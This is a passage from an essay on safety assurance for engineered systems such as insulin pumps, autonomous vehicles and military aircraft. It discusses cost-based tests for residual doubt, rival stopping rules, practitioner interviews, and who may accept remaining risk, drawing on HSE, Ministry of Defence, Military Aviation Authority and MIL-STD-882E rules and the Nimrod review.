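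With a disproportion factor of 10, only the developers of the conventional pump have to look for a loop. If they find none, the chance that their pump has one falls to about 0.2%, while people who use the new pump still face a 2% chance of the same harm. In general, if the analysis costs ten times as much, ten times as much doubt may be left in place, which here means 2.8% instead of 0.28%.

Novelty should also make a defect more likely, which strengthens the case for doing the analysis. At a 5% chance of a loop, the ratio for the new pump is 5.6 and its developers have to pay for the analysis. But this correction works only if they admit they know less about the new design than about the old one.

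Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, say that ALARP may be too rigorous for an immature technology, too lax, or both. It is rigorous because the developer must keep reducing an already acceptable risk as long as that is practicable, but lax because there may be no practicable way to reduce the risk to a level the people affected would accept.

The excessive strictness comes partly from counting the harm caused by delay as part of the sacrifice. Suppose a new pump is safer than the one it replaces, but the analysis would delay it by two months, and patients would suffer £30,000 of harm by staying on the old pump. At a 0.5% chance of a loop, the analysis prevents only £18,000 of harm, so patients are better off without it. But a developer who adds the harm from the delay to the sacrifice gets a ratio of 7.3, and a factor of 10 then requires the analysis.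 The factor is meant to favour safety over money, so the developer should subtract that harm from the benefit instead. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the regulator HSE's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, says that an option that reduces one risk very often creates or increases another, and that HSE examines the trade-off between them.

York's class of intolerable deficits, which cost cannot excuse, is the best reply to the charge of laxity. If the developers cannot afford the evidence, the new pump stays in the laboratory, or perhaps is used only on wards where nurses can watch it. But the strength of this reply depends on how reliably deficits are sorted into that class. The developers do the initial sorting, and those who cannot afford the evidence have a strong incentive to call an intolerable deficit potentially tolerable.

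HSE's limits on risk could be used to draw the boundary. Suppose a loop would kill 1 user in 100 each year. A 2% chance of a loop then adds 1 in 5,000 to each user's yearly risk of death, which is twice HSE's limit for members of the public. The deficit would be intolerable whatever the analysis cost. But HSE did not write its limits for medical devices, and a patient who needs insulin might accept more risk than a passer-by. The calculation also still relies on the 2% figure.

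Other safety standards define acceptable risk in words. Koopman and Widen quote ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, under which a risk is unreasonable if people judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, whoever writes the safety case defines "safe", so the developer may end up deciding how much risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen would rather treat safety as a set of constraints imposed by stakeholders. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. Some people would reject those cars, and a constraint on pedestrian deaths would give their objection some force. The constraint would not resolve disagreements between stakeholders.

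Whoever draws the boundary should do it before anyone knows what the evidence will cost. Otherwise developers can move it until they can afford to comply.

### Who estimates the cost?

The developers usually both estimate the cost of new evidence and pay for it. At a 0.5% chance of a loop, a factor of 10 requires the £100,000 analysis. If the developers instead estimate its cost at £180,000, the ratio exceeds 10 and they can refuse to do it.

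Koopman and Widen see the same temptation in how companies read standards, because a firm that cares mainly about compliance will choose the cheapest interpretation. Reinhardt (2013), in *Safety Assurance of Aviation Systems*, studied military aircraft projects in Australia and concluded that incentives are a major factor in whether safety standards work. He was concerned with how incentives and disincentives in contracts affect people's decisions about risk and evidence.

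If a supplier refuses to collect evidence, someone else may have to pay for it. Hawkins and Kelly report that on large defence projects, the company that integrates the suppliers' software often has to do a lot of expensive extra work, partly because the suppliers have provided too little evidence. A supplier who knows the code might be able to run an analysis for £100,000 that would cost the integrator £300,000. The cost test should use the lowest cost at which anyone on the project could get the evidence.

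Developers can also make evidence expensive by waiting. Recording which version of the software each test used costs almost nothing if somebody does it during testing. A year later, the only remedy may be to repeat the tests. If the developers can then use the cost of repeating them as a reason not to, they are excused by their own neglect. An assessor could instead consider what the evidence would have cost when the developers should have seen the need for it. This will sometimes force them to spend more than the evidence is now worth, but the next project will probably keep better records.

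A defender of ACARP can reply that cost is the easiest number in the calculation to check. An assessor can ask another firm for a quotation, but can't do that for the probability of a loop. Lowering that probability from 0.5% to 0.27% has about the same effect on the ratio as raising the price by 80%, so a developer who wanted to cheat would do better to understate the probability. The burden of proof also helps, because an estimate that the developers cannot support should count against them.

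Separating the two judgements would help more. In 2001 HSE used two committees to set limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances. One considered the scientific evidence, and the other weighed the risks to health against the cost and effort of reducing exposure. Similarly, the engineers who estimate the probability of a loop don't need to know what the analysis would cost.

Assessors need to be able to challenge what they are told, but safety engineers seem to have given this less attention. Spriggs (2019), in *Sufficient Assurance?*, notes that Safety-Critical Systems Club meetings had often covered how to present assurance but never how to receive it. Assessors should also remember that incentives can favour too much evidence as well as too little, since a consultant who charges by the day has a financial reason to say that the client needs more.

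### Gaps that nobody has listed

Developers can weigh a deficit only after somebody has noticed it. HSE distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance. People facing uncertainty know which factors matter but cannot say precisely how likely or how bad the effects are. Ignorance means they are unaware of a factor, as when a list of hazards is incomplete.

Koopman and Widen think this is a serious problem for self-driving cars, which may face a very large number of hazards that each occur very rarely. In their example, a vision system was trained on too few images of people in yellow clothes, so it might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. If there were 10,000 such hazards, and a car met each one once in 10 million hours of driving on average, it would meet one of them about every 1,000 hours. A million hours of testing would reveal only about 950 of the 10,000. Even if the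 developers fixed all of those, about 90% of the danger would remain, spread across hazards that would each look negligible if listed separately.

No rule can be applied to a problem that nobody has thought of, but developers can weigh the cost of another search and estimate how much the last one missed. Suppose two reviewers separately look for problems in the pump's safety case. One finds 20 and the other finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found 60% of the problems the first one found. If she also found 60% of all the problems, the total is 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25. The two have found 23 between them, so about 2 are missing. If only 3 problems were on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of 100, with 68 still missing.

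The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. In practice, a problem that one reviewer misses is often hard for the other to see too, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate. The estimate is still useful because it lets the developers record a specific deficit instead of a vague worry, and compare the price of a third reviewer with what that reviewer is likely to find.

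HSE's own remedies for ignorance are to involve many disciplines and communities of interest, and to be open early enough for people with other views to object. It took this seriously enough to use about a quarter of its resources in 2001 to establish sound information about risk.

Some safeguards also work against problems that nobody has listed. A timer stops a pump that has hung, whether the cause was a loop or something the developers never thought of. After release, companies can watch for problems they did not foresee. Koopman and Widen prefer UL 4600 to ISO 21448, another vehicle standard, in this respect. Both provide for improvement after release, but ISO 21448 presumes that developers will have reached an acceptable level of risk before the first car goes on sale. UL 4600 requires developers to track measures of safety performance and act on feedback from the road, because their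 initial estimate may be wrong.

### When the harm could be catastrophic

Suppose a company wants to release a genetically modified microbe that could do £10 billion of harm if it spread. Some experts put the chance of that at 1 in a million, others at 1 in 1,000. A £1 million study would settle whether the microbe can spread, and the company would cancel the release if it could. The study would prevent £10,000 of expected harm on the lower estimate, which is a hundredth of its cost, and £10 million on the higher one, which is ten times its cost.

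Averaging the estimates does not help much. If the company gives the higher estimate a weight of 1%, the ratio is 9.1, and under a factor of 10 it must do the study. If the weight is 0.5%, the ratio is 16.7 and the company can refuse. Nobody could justify choosing one of those weights over the other. An average is also a poor guide when the harm would be irreversible, because there may be no later releases in which good luck could offset bad.

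HSE has a separate approach for cases like this, based on the precautionary principle. Its policy is to invoke the principle when two conditions hold:

- **There is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur**, even if the chance is remote. The reason may be that the activity resembles others known to be dangerous, or that there is a sound theoretical explanation of how it could cause harm.
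- **The uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment.** Nobody can evaluate the possible outcomes with enough confidence to go on to the next stage.

HSE then constructs credible scenarios of how the harm could happen and assumes a likelihood and consequences for each. The scenarios range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, depending on how much uncertainty there is. For example, if people suspect that a chemical causes cancer, HSE may assume that it does, and the chemical then comes under very strict controls. The company with the microbe would have to assume that it spreads and show that people would be safe anyway, for instance because the strain cannot survive outdoors.

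HSE also does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, though it gives some weight to a thorough search that keeps finding nothing. As uncertainty grows, it moves towards stricter measures, particularly where the harm would be irreversible or would affect future generations. It may consider a ban if the benefits cannot justify the risks. HSE does not accept that a company may pursue an activity just because controls are available. Its nuclear inspectors would not license a reactor of the Chernobyl type in Britain, because in certain conditions the nuclear reaction speeds up when cooling water turns to steam. HSE bases this decision on the design and mentions no estimate of how often those conditions would arise.

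The precautionary principle changes the order of work for a developer who follows ACARP and would usually respond to a serious deficit by looking for more evidence. Under the principle, uncertainty is no excuse for delay, so the company should contain the microbe first and study it afterwards. If it released the microbe during the study, even an excellent study might come too late.

Cost still plays a part in precautionary decisions. HSE quotes a definition from a 1992 United Nations conference that covers only "cost effective measures". The choice of scenario also matters a great deal, since someone with enough imagination could describe a worst case for almost any technology. HSE's demand for a good reason excludes pure speculation. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises the evidence behind British regulation, adds that weak evidence is not enough to invoke the principle.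 A policy maker has to show that nobody is likely to be able to assess the risk adequately. Developers and their critics should therefore not expect to invoke precaution whenever an estimate is awkward.

HSE's guidance is more than 20 years old, and HSE (2025) says it is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors. It has moved the 2001 document to the National Archives and is republishing the framework for tolerable risk as web pages, but it does not intend to change the framework's principles.

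### Three rival rules and one missing analysis

If a cost test is so easily misused, another way of deciding how much confidence is enough might be better. A standard could prescribe the evidence according to how critical the system is, as with integrity levels. An assessor could demand a fixed level of confidence in each claim. Or the developers could work until no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call this condition indefeasibility in *Assurance 2.0*, their proposal for more rigorous safety cases.

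The table applies each rule to the pump's missing loop analysis, at its original price of £100,000. It assumes that the standard prescribes the analysis for this kind of pump and reviewers using indefeasibility would tolerate up to £10,000 of expected harm from a single doubt. The timer prevents 95% of the harm from a loop.

| Rule | 0.5% chance of a loop | 0.2% chance of a loop | 0.5% chance, with a timer fitted |
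|---|---|---|---|
| ACARP with a factor of 10 | Run the analysis | Leave the deficit | Leave the deficit |
| Evidence prescribed by integrity level | Run the analysis | Run the analysis | Run it, unless the timer lowers the level |
| 99% confidence in the claim | Leave the deficit | Leave the deficit | Leave the deficit |
| 99.9% confidence in the claim | Run the analysis | Run the analysis | Run the analysis |
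| Indefeasibility | Resolve the doubt | Record the doubt | Record the doubt |

**Integrity levels** leave developers the least room to argue. ISO 26262, for example, bases the level on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. The level determines what the developers must produce, so they know this before they sign a contract, and an assessor can check whether they have produced it. But they may have to pay for an analysis of a 20-line routine that obviously contains no loop, and if the standard's list of requirements omits something that matters for an unusual pump, nobody has to supply it. New technology is the hardest case, because the committee that wrote the list may have had older systems in mind.

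The committee still had to judge proportion, but it did so once, for a typical system. Developers can also be left with some of that judgement. At Hawkins and Kelly's second-highest level, for example, they must again apply the test of reasonable practicability. Levels are also coarse. Hawkins and Kelly use the same criteria to judge the trustworthiness of evidence at their high and medium levels.

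**A fixed confidence threshold** will not suit every system, although it looks more precise. For the original pump, ACARP with a factor of 10 lets the developers skip the analysis once they are 99.72% sure that there is no loop. If the analysis costs £1 million, they need to be only 97.2% sure. If it costs £100,000 and the pump already has a timer, 93.8% is enough. If the cost test is right, a single threshold of 99% is too lax for the first of these pumps and too strict for the third. An assessor could set a different threshold for each system, but would then need to consider the stakes and the price of evidence, as ACARP already requires.

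A threshold does have one advantage for novel systems. If the evidence needed to reach it is too expensive, the developers have to give up the system rather than use it without that evidence.

Developers can also reach a threshold without learning anything. If they begin 99% sure that there is no loop, they meet a 99% threshold before they run a single test. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how well the evidence discriminates between the claim and its opposite. One measure they describe is

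(*P*(evidence if true) − *P*(evidence if false)) ÷ (*P*(evidence if true) + *P*(evidence if false))

which is 0 for worthless evidence and 1 for conclusive support. Suppose a loop would occur so rarely that a faulty pump has a 95% chance of passing every test. Passing the tests then scores only 0.03, and raises the developers' confidence from 99% to 99.05%. The loop analysis, which misses one loop in ten, scores 0.82 if it finds nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers into the formula, but they think that even asking the question with answers such as "low" and "high" exposes weak evidence.

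Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some doubts will always remain, and they still count a case as **indefeasible** if the developers know about those doubts, have examined them and have made a conscious decision about each. A case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about, so an incomplete search for doubts is a defect in the case itself. Indefeasibility is very hard to establish because nobody can show that a search was complete.

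In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) call indefeasibility the stopping criterion for both building and evaluating a case. Under their approach, developers must eliminate or mitigate any remaining doubt whose risk is above the threshold for concern. They may record a doubt below the threshold as minor, but they have to watch the total, because 10 minor doubts might be acceptable where 100 would not. They may also leave doubts that would be negligible even in large numbers, such as some warnings about programming style. If reviewers suspect that a step in the reasoning is wrong, the developers must always resolve that doubt, however small its risk.

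They also give a limit on how far small doubts can add up. The chance that the top claim is false is at most the sum of the chances that each doubt is justified. For the safety case with 50 doubts of 1% each, the limit is 50%, even if the doubts share a cause.

The judgement about proportion is now made in setting the threshold for concern, which Bloomfield and Rushby leave to "best-efforts expert review". In the pump example, a 0.5% chance of a loop amounts to £20,000 of expected harm, so reviewers who set the threshold at £10,000 would insist that the developers deal with it, while reviewers who set it at £25,000 would let them record it. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow doubts to remain if they are "unavoidable", which often depends on how much someone is willing to pay to avoid them. For less critical systems, they openly accept trading effort and cost against confidence.

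Indefeasibility is laxer than ACARP in one respect. Suppose a doubt carries £8,000 of expected harm and a £500 check would settle it. ACARP requires the developers to run the check, but indefeasibility depends only on the size of the risk, so they can record the doubt and leave it unresolved. Indefeasibility is stricter about significant doubts, because developers cannot justify leaving one in place by showing that it would be expensive to resolve.

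A sensible combination would use indefeasibility to make developers look for doubts, a limit on risk to determine which doubts can't be left in place on grounds of cost, and ACARP to deal with the rest. A prescribed list could reduce argument where the technology is familiar. The combination would take more work than any single rule, and developers already complain about the workload.

### How practitioners gain confidence

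Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed people who had written or reviewed assurance cases for real systems. An assurance case is like a safety case but may also concern other qualities, such as security. They invited 29 people from their professional networks, and 19 took part. The participants had worked in assurance for an average of 16 years. Thirteen were in North America, four in the United Kingdom and two elsewhere in Europe. The most common background was the car industry, followed by aviation and defence.

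One interviewer asked everyone the same questions. Two analysts labelled each passage of the transcripts separately, then met to discuss their differences. They agreed on 57% of the detailed labels before the discussion and 97% after it. The higher figure shows that these two analysts could reach a common view, but another pair might have reached a different one.

| Method of gaining confidence | Participants who had used it |
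|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Looking for "defeaters", meaning doubts that could defeat the argument | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Checking each step of the argument in turn | 5 |
| Calculating confidence as a number | 2 |

One participant's organisation first looked for defeaters after producing safety cases for several releases of its product. It found about 25 problems it had missed, around 12 of them hard to fix. This is only one organisation's recollection, but it suggests that ordinary review can overlook a lot. Another participant thought people trusted peer review too much. Those who used defeaters generally valued them, but complained that there was no clear point at which to stop looking. Indefeasibility is supposed to supply that point, but these participants evidently did not find it obvious in practice.

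Thirteen participants disliked numerical methods. They doubted that the results were trustworthy, and some said that a number with no basis was worse than no number, because managers might believe it. Ten had trouble interpreting the results. Diemert and colleagues give the example of a calculated confidence of 0.82. Nobody can say whether that is enough to deploy a system, or whether 0.87 would be. None of the 13 critics had clearly used such a method on a real system, so they weren't reporting that the methods had failed in use. But Diemert and colleagues cite other evidence that supports the critics. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of these methods, with little success and some implausible results.

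Numerical methods also need a lot of input. One method based on Bayesian networks, which pass probabilities from claim to claim, needs two numbers for each claim or piece of evidence in the argument. An industrial case may have about 500 of these, so somebody has to choose and defend about 1,000 numbers.

The sample is small, and the researchers knew many of the participants directly or indirectly. They don't claim that the figures represent the whole profession. The questions were mostly open, so participants may have used methods they didn't think to mention. The sample also doesn't include people who assure dangerous systems without writing assurance cases.

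The most common barrier, named by 13 participants, was extra work, and several said it was hard to justify to the managers who controlled schedules and budgets. Twelve mentioned a lack of usable guidance, and nine worried about how to gain confidence in the method itself. Only six had used the results to support a decision to deploy a system, while 14 had used them to communicate with managers and others with an interest in the system.

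Cost therefore already limits how closely these practitioners examine their doubts, but none of the three most common methods involves comparing cost with benefit. A manager who cancels a second review to meet a deadline has in effect applied a cost test, probably without recording it. Under ACARP, the manager would have to write down what the review would have cost and what it might have found, and someone else could then disagree.

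## Who may accept what remains?

Writing down the reason for leaving a doubt in place lets other people disagree with it, but somebody still has to decide whether the system goes into use. Suppose nobody has measured how far BAE Systems' driverless vehicle drifts after it loses the satellite signal, and the army wants to use the vehicle in an exercise next month. The supplier's engineer who noticed the gap knows best what is missing. An independent assessor can judge whether the other evidence makes up for it. A commander will have to answer for any injury the vehicle causes, and the soldiers walking beside it risk being hit.

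None of these people can easily do another's job. The engineer can't judge whether the exercise is worth the risk, and the commander probably can't judge the quality of the motion-sensor simulations. Combining the roles also creates bad incentives. An engineer who had to accept every deficit personally would have a reason not to find any, and an assessor who had accepted one would be reluctant to admit later that it mattered.

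### A decision for managers

In York's 2009 guidance, Menon and colleagues give managers final responsibility for deciding whether to accept the remaining doubt, while experts such as an independent safety adviser judge whether the evidence is technically sufficient. The project must record who took part in each decision and, where appropriate, keep the supporting documents, which would let an investigator find out who knew what.

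Each decision has one of four outcomes. The meaning of each outcome depends on whether the managers are doing an ordinary review of the safety argument or the project is already in the containment phase, which is for deficits that nobody can justify under the original plan.

| Outcome | Ordinary review | Containment phase |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The team has justified every deficit found so far | Not available |
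| Proceed with further safety work | The team knows how it will justify the remaining deficit | Add assurance work to the plan, or manage the risk elsewhere in the system |
| Repeat steps | Redo or change part of the work on the argument | Halt further development until the team has reduced the deficit |
| Terminate | Enter the containment phase | Consider changing what the software is used for, or where |

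Menon and colleagues want managers to choose "terminate" only after they have considered every reasonable way of continuing the project.

The developers have more power than the table shows. Managers hold the ordinary review only if the developers believe they have justified each deficit as far as they can at that stage, or will be able to justify it later. If the developers think they will never be able to justify one, the project goes into containment without that review. Managers can also start the containment phase if they see serious problems in the safety case. They then need a report on the deficit, including any known effects on the whole system, and a comparison of the possible remedies.

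The scheme is vaguer about who counts as management. Menon and colleagues say that the main contractor could take some of these decisions and the Ministry of Defence others, but that the two would more likely work together. Their interests differ, though, because the contractor's manager wants to deliver the vehicle and may never stand near it. Recording that manager's name makes it easier to hold somebody to account, but it doesn't show that the manager was entitled to accept a risk to soldiers.

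### When a deficit changes hands

Suppose the company that supplies the navigation system cannot afford the skid trials that would measure the drift. It proposes to rely on another company's obstacle sensor, which will stop the vehicle if anyone is in the way. Under York's containment rules, the proposal needs approval across the entire system.

The navigation supplier cannot settle this alone. Suppose the obstacle sensor misses 1 person in 100. Its makers expected it to be needed about once a year, so they expected a collision about once a century. If the unmeasured drift takes the vehicle into somebody's path ten times a year, there will be a collision about once a decade. The sensor would be as good as its makers claimed, but their safety case assumed it would be needed a tenth as often. A skid that throws off the motion sensors might also point the obstacle sensor in the wrong direction,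 and only somebody who can see both designs would notice.

Companies therefore have to exchange information. The sensor's makers need to know how much the rest of the vehicle depends on it, but Menon and colleagues warn that contracts often hinder this exchange. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for its procurement projects, whoever is responsible for the larger system should be satisfied that each piece of equipment is safe enough for it. The project also has to reconcile the separate safety cases.

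A deficit can also pass from the buyer to the operator. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, requires in *RA 1205* that each aircraft safety case have exactly one owner at a time. For a new aircraft, the first owner is the official in charge of the procurement programme. The operating duty holder, who will be responsible for flying the aircraft in service, must take over the case before in-service flying puts anybody's life at risk. Whoever is responsible for the test flights owns a separate case for them.

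A duty holder who saw the safety case only at the handover would have little say in its contents. By then the ministry has bought the aircraft, and the programme's money may have run out. The authority therefore wants the duty holder to endorse the case earlier, when the programme seeks approval for its outline and full business cases, and to endorse any later decision that could affect the safety argument. The official must also get an independent check of the case immediately before the transfer. Organisations that supply parts of the case have to tell its owner about any deficiency that might affect it. These safeguards are weaker early in a programme, when there may be no duty holder yet and the case is endorsed by a representative who won't have to live with the consequences.

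Acceptance doesn't carry over from one operator to another either, and two operators who use the same aircraft type in different ways each need their own safety case. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RI 2022 03* (2022), an instruction on contractor-operated flying, the officials who release an aircraft for military service consider only military operations and the military duty holders' ownership of the risk. A contractor that borrows the aircraft cannot rely on that release as proof that the remaining doubts are acceptable for its own flights.

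### What a signature commits people to

A British employer can pay somebody else to do safety work but cannot pass on the legal duty. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), a flash fire had burned a contractor's employee who was repairing a tank at a chemical plant. The House of Lords upheld the plant owner's conviction because the repair was part of the owner's undertaking, even though another firm employed the man. The Ministry of Defence similarly treats following an adviser or complying with a regulator as evidence of good practice, but holds that the project keeps its safety responsibilities.

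The ministry distinguishes three things that people may do when they sign a safety case report:

- **Agree:** confirm that the report fairly represents the current situation, as far as the signatory knows.
- **Endorse:** assert that it meets the relevant policy, procedures and good practice.
- **Authorise:** assert that it may be issued, and accept responsibility.

An engineer could agree with a report that the vehicle is dangerous, and an auditor could endorse the report as properly prepared. Only the person who authorises the report accepts any risk. The ministry admits that other documents use these words differently. In its shipping regulations, for instance, the duty holder "endorses" the report.

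People sign only the report, which summarises the safety case at one date. The ministry's procedure states explicitly that nobody can approve the whole body of evidence. Everyone who signs may therefore miss a deficit that the summary leaves out.

The Ministry of Defence (2020) lets some safety staff give its procurement body's final signature, but only on the documents named in their formal delegation. They must refer important decisions outside that delegation to others. If a safety case concludes that a system is not safe enough, the duty holder on the operating side should decide whether to use it. For land systems, the duty holder and the person in the project with delegated safety responsibility sign the case together each time it changes.

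In military aviation, the operating duty holder issues a personal Safety Statement declaring that every current or foreseeable risk to life is ALARP and tolerable within a clearly defined context. The statement also covers areas of concern and any risk that a more senior person now owns. The duty holder reviews it at least once a year and presents it to a senior duty holder. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA1210 Issue 9*, in force until a new issue appeared in June 2026, duty holders are always accountable for operating risk in their area. Only a senior duty holder or someone above that level may hold a risk that might cause concern in wider society, and the Secretary of State should be told about it.

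The United States armed forces tie the seniority of the decision more directly to the size of the risk. Under their standard practice for system safety, MIL-STD-882E (2012, amended 2023), engineers rate each hazard by how severe an accident would be and how probable it is, and a matrix turns the two ratings into a risk level. Under the Department of Defense's acquisition rules, a programme manager may accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the executive who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks to the head of acquisition for the whole service. Somebody must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree.

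Under the Space Industry Act 2018, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) is the licensing regulator that decides whether a company may launch a rocket from Britain. It must be satisfied that the company has taken all reasonable steps to make the risk to the public ALARP, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company writes the safety case and remains responsible for the launch. But if the CAA finds a gap in the evidence too serious, the company may not launch, even if it is willing to accept that gap.

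### Doubt can send the decision to the wrong person

The American matrix works well if engineers know the probability of an accident. With an assurance deficit, they may not. Suppose a flaw in an aircraft's fuel system could cause a fatal explosion. The engineers estimate the chance of this at 1 in 2 million over the aircraft's life, but there is a 5% chance that they have misunderstood the fuel system and the true figure is 1 in 100. (I.e. the average is 0.95 × 0.0000005 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 2,000.) The standard's example probability bands give these results:

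| Treatment of the doubt | Chance of an explosion | Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1 in 2 million | Medium | Programme manager |
| Average over both possibilities | About 1 in 2,000 | Serious | Executive for a group of programmes |
| Assume the worse possibility | 1 in 100 | High | Head of acquisition for the service |

For the same aircraft and the same evidence, the decision could fall to any of three people. Very little doubt is enough to take it away from the programme manager. If the engineers average over both possibilities, the risk stays medium only while they are at least 99.995% sure of their low estimate, and few analyses of complex equipment justify that much confidence.

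This gives a programme manager a reason not to examine the estimate too closely. A manager who treats the estimate as certain may accept the risk and keep to the schedule, while one who is more honest and records the 5% doubt has to explain it to a superior and loses authority over the decision.

The British rules have a similar gap. In a Safety Statement, the duty holder declares that risks are ALARP and tolerable, but does not separately declare how sure they are. They could mention a deficit under areas of concern, but the form of the statement encourages people to settle on the size of the risk first. The Military Aviation Authority's *Notice of Authorized Amendment* (2024) clarified that RA 1210 requires only the risks a duty holder *holds*, not every risk to life, to be ALARP and tolerable. That is reasonable, because nobody can vouch for a risk that has never reached them, but it means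 that a doubt may belong to no duty holder until somebody has expressed it as a risk.

The Ministry of Defence has one escalation route that doesn't depend on the size of the risk. If a project cannot produce a sufficiently robust safety argument because it lacks resources, information or support from others, it should tell senior managers and commanding officers. If the problem is difficult to resolve, the project or its independent auditor should ask the defence safety regulator for advice and help with arbitration. The route is useful only if the project or its auditor acknowledges that the argument is weak.

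### The Nimrod's open hazards

The *Nimrod Review* (2009) shows what can happen when nobody takes responsibility for a doubt. Nimrod XV230 caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The review concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot air duct. BAE Systems had prepared most of the safety case that missed this danger, with QinetiQ as independent adviser and a Ministry of Defence project team as the customer.

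Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. These included the fire hazard from the duct. At a meeting with the customer in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and it did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ indicated that it was satisfied without having read the reports. The project team later classified the outstanding hazards itself, on a basis that Haddon-Cave called manifestly inadequate, and rated the fire hazard as tolerable.

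In this case, engineers had recorded that something was missing. The failure came afterwards, because each of the three organisations treated the open items as somebody else's job. Their combined approval therefore protected the crew less than one careful reader would have. BAE Systems could point to its recommendations for further work, and the project team could point to an independent adviser who seemed content.

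An unclassified hazard also has no position in a risk matrix, so the matrix cannot show who is senior enough to accept it until somebody classifies it. In the Nimrod's case, the hazard should have gone up the chain of command because it was unclassified. Instead, a team that wanted to complete the safety case classified it as tolerable, which left no reason to involve anyone more senior.

The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 after the review, and this history makes the rule that each safety case has one owner easier to understand. Under the ministry's current procedure, a project that cannot reduce a risk to ALARP before the report is authorised should list the risk as an uncompleted action in its hazard log, the project's register of hazards. The safety committee agrees who is responsible for the action. The project should also resolve any deficiencies its advisers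 have raised before the report is authorised. If somebody had read the log, these rules would have made the Nimrod's open hazards harder to overlook.

### Matching the signatory to the doubt

One possible fix is to require more senior approval for deficits with a more serious impact. But the developers are usually the first to judge impact, and could call it low to avoid the delay of getting senior approval. It helps to base the level of approval on something easier to check, such as how much of the evidence is missing.

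The Military Aviation Authority's *Release To Service and Equipment Not Basic to the Air System* (2025), a consultation draft, distinguishes two kinds of exceptional clearance for military aircraft. An *operational emergency clearance* is for flying that is likely to be riskier than the aircraft's design target, for example when crews face enemy action. A *clearance with limited evidence* is for an assurance deficit, where officials believe the flying is within the target but lack the full safety assessment that would confirm it. The authority that releases aircraft to service can issue a limited-evidence clearance for part of an aircraft or its use, but the Secretary of State for Defence must authorise one for the whole aircraft.

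Unlike the American matrix, this sets the level of authority by how much evidence is missing. It still leaves a lot to judgement. Officials must believe "on the balance of available evidence" that the aircraft meets its target, but there is no figure for how strongly the evidence must favour that conclusion. Evidence that favours it only slightly would be a poor reason to fly. A small gap can also be more dangerous than a large one, since one untested valve might matter more than many missing reports about the cabin.

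The draft also allows officials to prohibit a piece of equipment or a way of flying because there is "insufficient knowledge" of how likely a severe hazard is, without first showing that the risk is high. This power is useful because the person who wants to fly then has to supply the knowledge.

A second repair is to let the worst *credible* risk determine how senior the decision-maker must be. In the fuel system example, the decision would go to the head of acquisition until somebody showed that the 1 in 100 figure was wrong. The programme manager would then have a reason to investigate, because good evidence would return the decision to their level. Senior officers would also have had to decide whether to accept the Nimrod's unclassified hazards.

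The rule would cover too many hazards, because somebody can describe a credible disaster for most of those on an aircraft. A head of acquisition who has to sign off 200 hazards in a few days will read very few of them. The rule therefore needs some filter, such as requiring a specific reason to believe the worse figure. HSE applies a similar filter before it takes precautions against a serious harm whose probability nobody can assess.

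MIL-STD-882E already applies a limited form of this rule to software. The standard ties the amount of analysis and testing to how much control the software has and how severe an accident would be. If a project leaves out some of the work required for the most critical software, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal assessment so that a senior official can accept the high risk. The manager can't avoid this choice by guessing that the software is probably fine. Missing work on less critical software counts as a serious, medium or low risk. But the rule covers only work that the standard prescribes, so a project could complete all of it and still have a doubt that the standard's writers didn't anticipate.

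In the Nimrod case, QinetiQ's approval was worthless because nobody had read the reports, and giving the assessor a veto would not have made anyone read them. A veto may still seem attractive because an assessor has less to gain from meeting the schedule and nobody could ignore a refusal. But people blame an assessor who allows a fatal flight and seldom one who delays a rescue helicopter by a year, so an assessor with a veto will tend to demand too much. The assessor would also, in effect, be accepting risk on behalf of an operation that somebody else understands better.

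The Ministry of Defence lets projects overrule independent advice if they justify the decision in writing with clear evidence. If advisers keep raising a safety concern and the project keeps discounting it, a more senior official must endorse the project's argument and, where appropriate, pass it further up. The official must also consider the combined significance of several pieces of advice, since a project could have a plausible answer to each one and still have a serious problem overall.

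This is better than a veto because it moves the decision to somebody with a wider view and leaves a record, but it relies on the adviser being persistent. When the deficit is serious, the assessor's first written objection should be enough to send the decision up one level. Assessors would probably be more willing to object in this way than to use a veto, since the flight could still go ahead.

The assessor must also be free to object. The Military Aviation Authority wants a safety case's independent checker to be competent and not unduly influenced by "commercial, peer or rank / status pressures". It requires this check before the aircraft enters service. After that, the duty holder carries out the yearly assurance, mainly through a working group they chair. The authority tells duty holders to strongly consider another independent check if the aircraft's use changes. Even so, the same person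 may approve the case and review it for years, and can easily get used to a doubt that seemed acceptable in the first year.

### Acceptance that runs out

A deficit accepted for one exercise can become permanent without anyone noticing, but an expiry date forces somebody to look at it again. Under the draft rules on release to service, a clearance with limited evidence should last no longer than five years, and officials should review it at least every 12 months. The Military Aviation Authority's *NAA 15 34* (2015) introduced the five-year limit for an earlier version of the rules.

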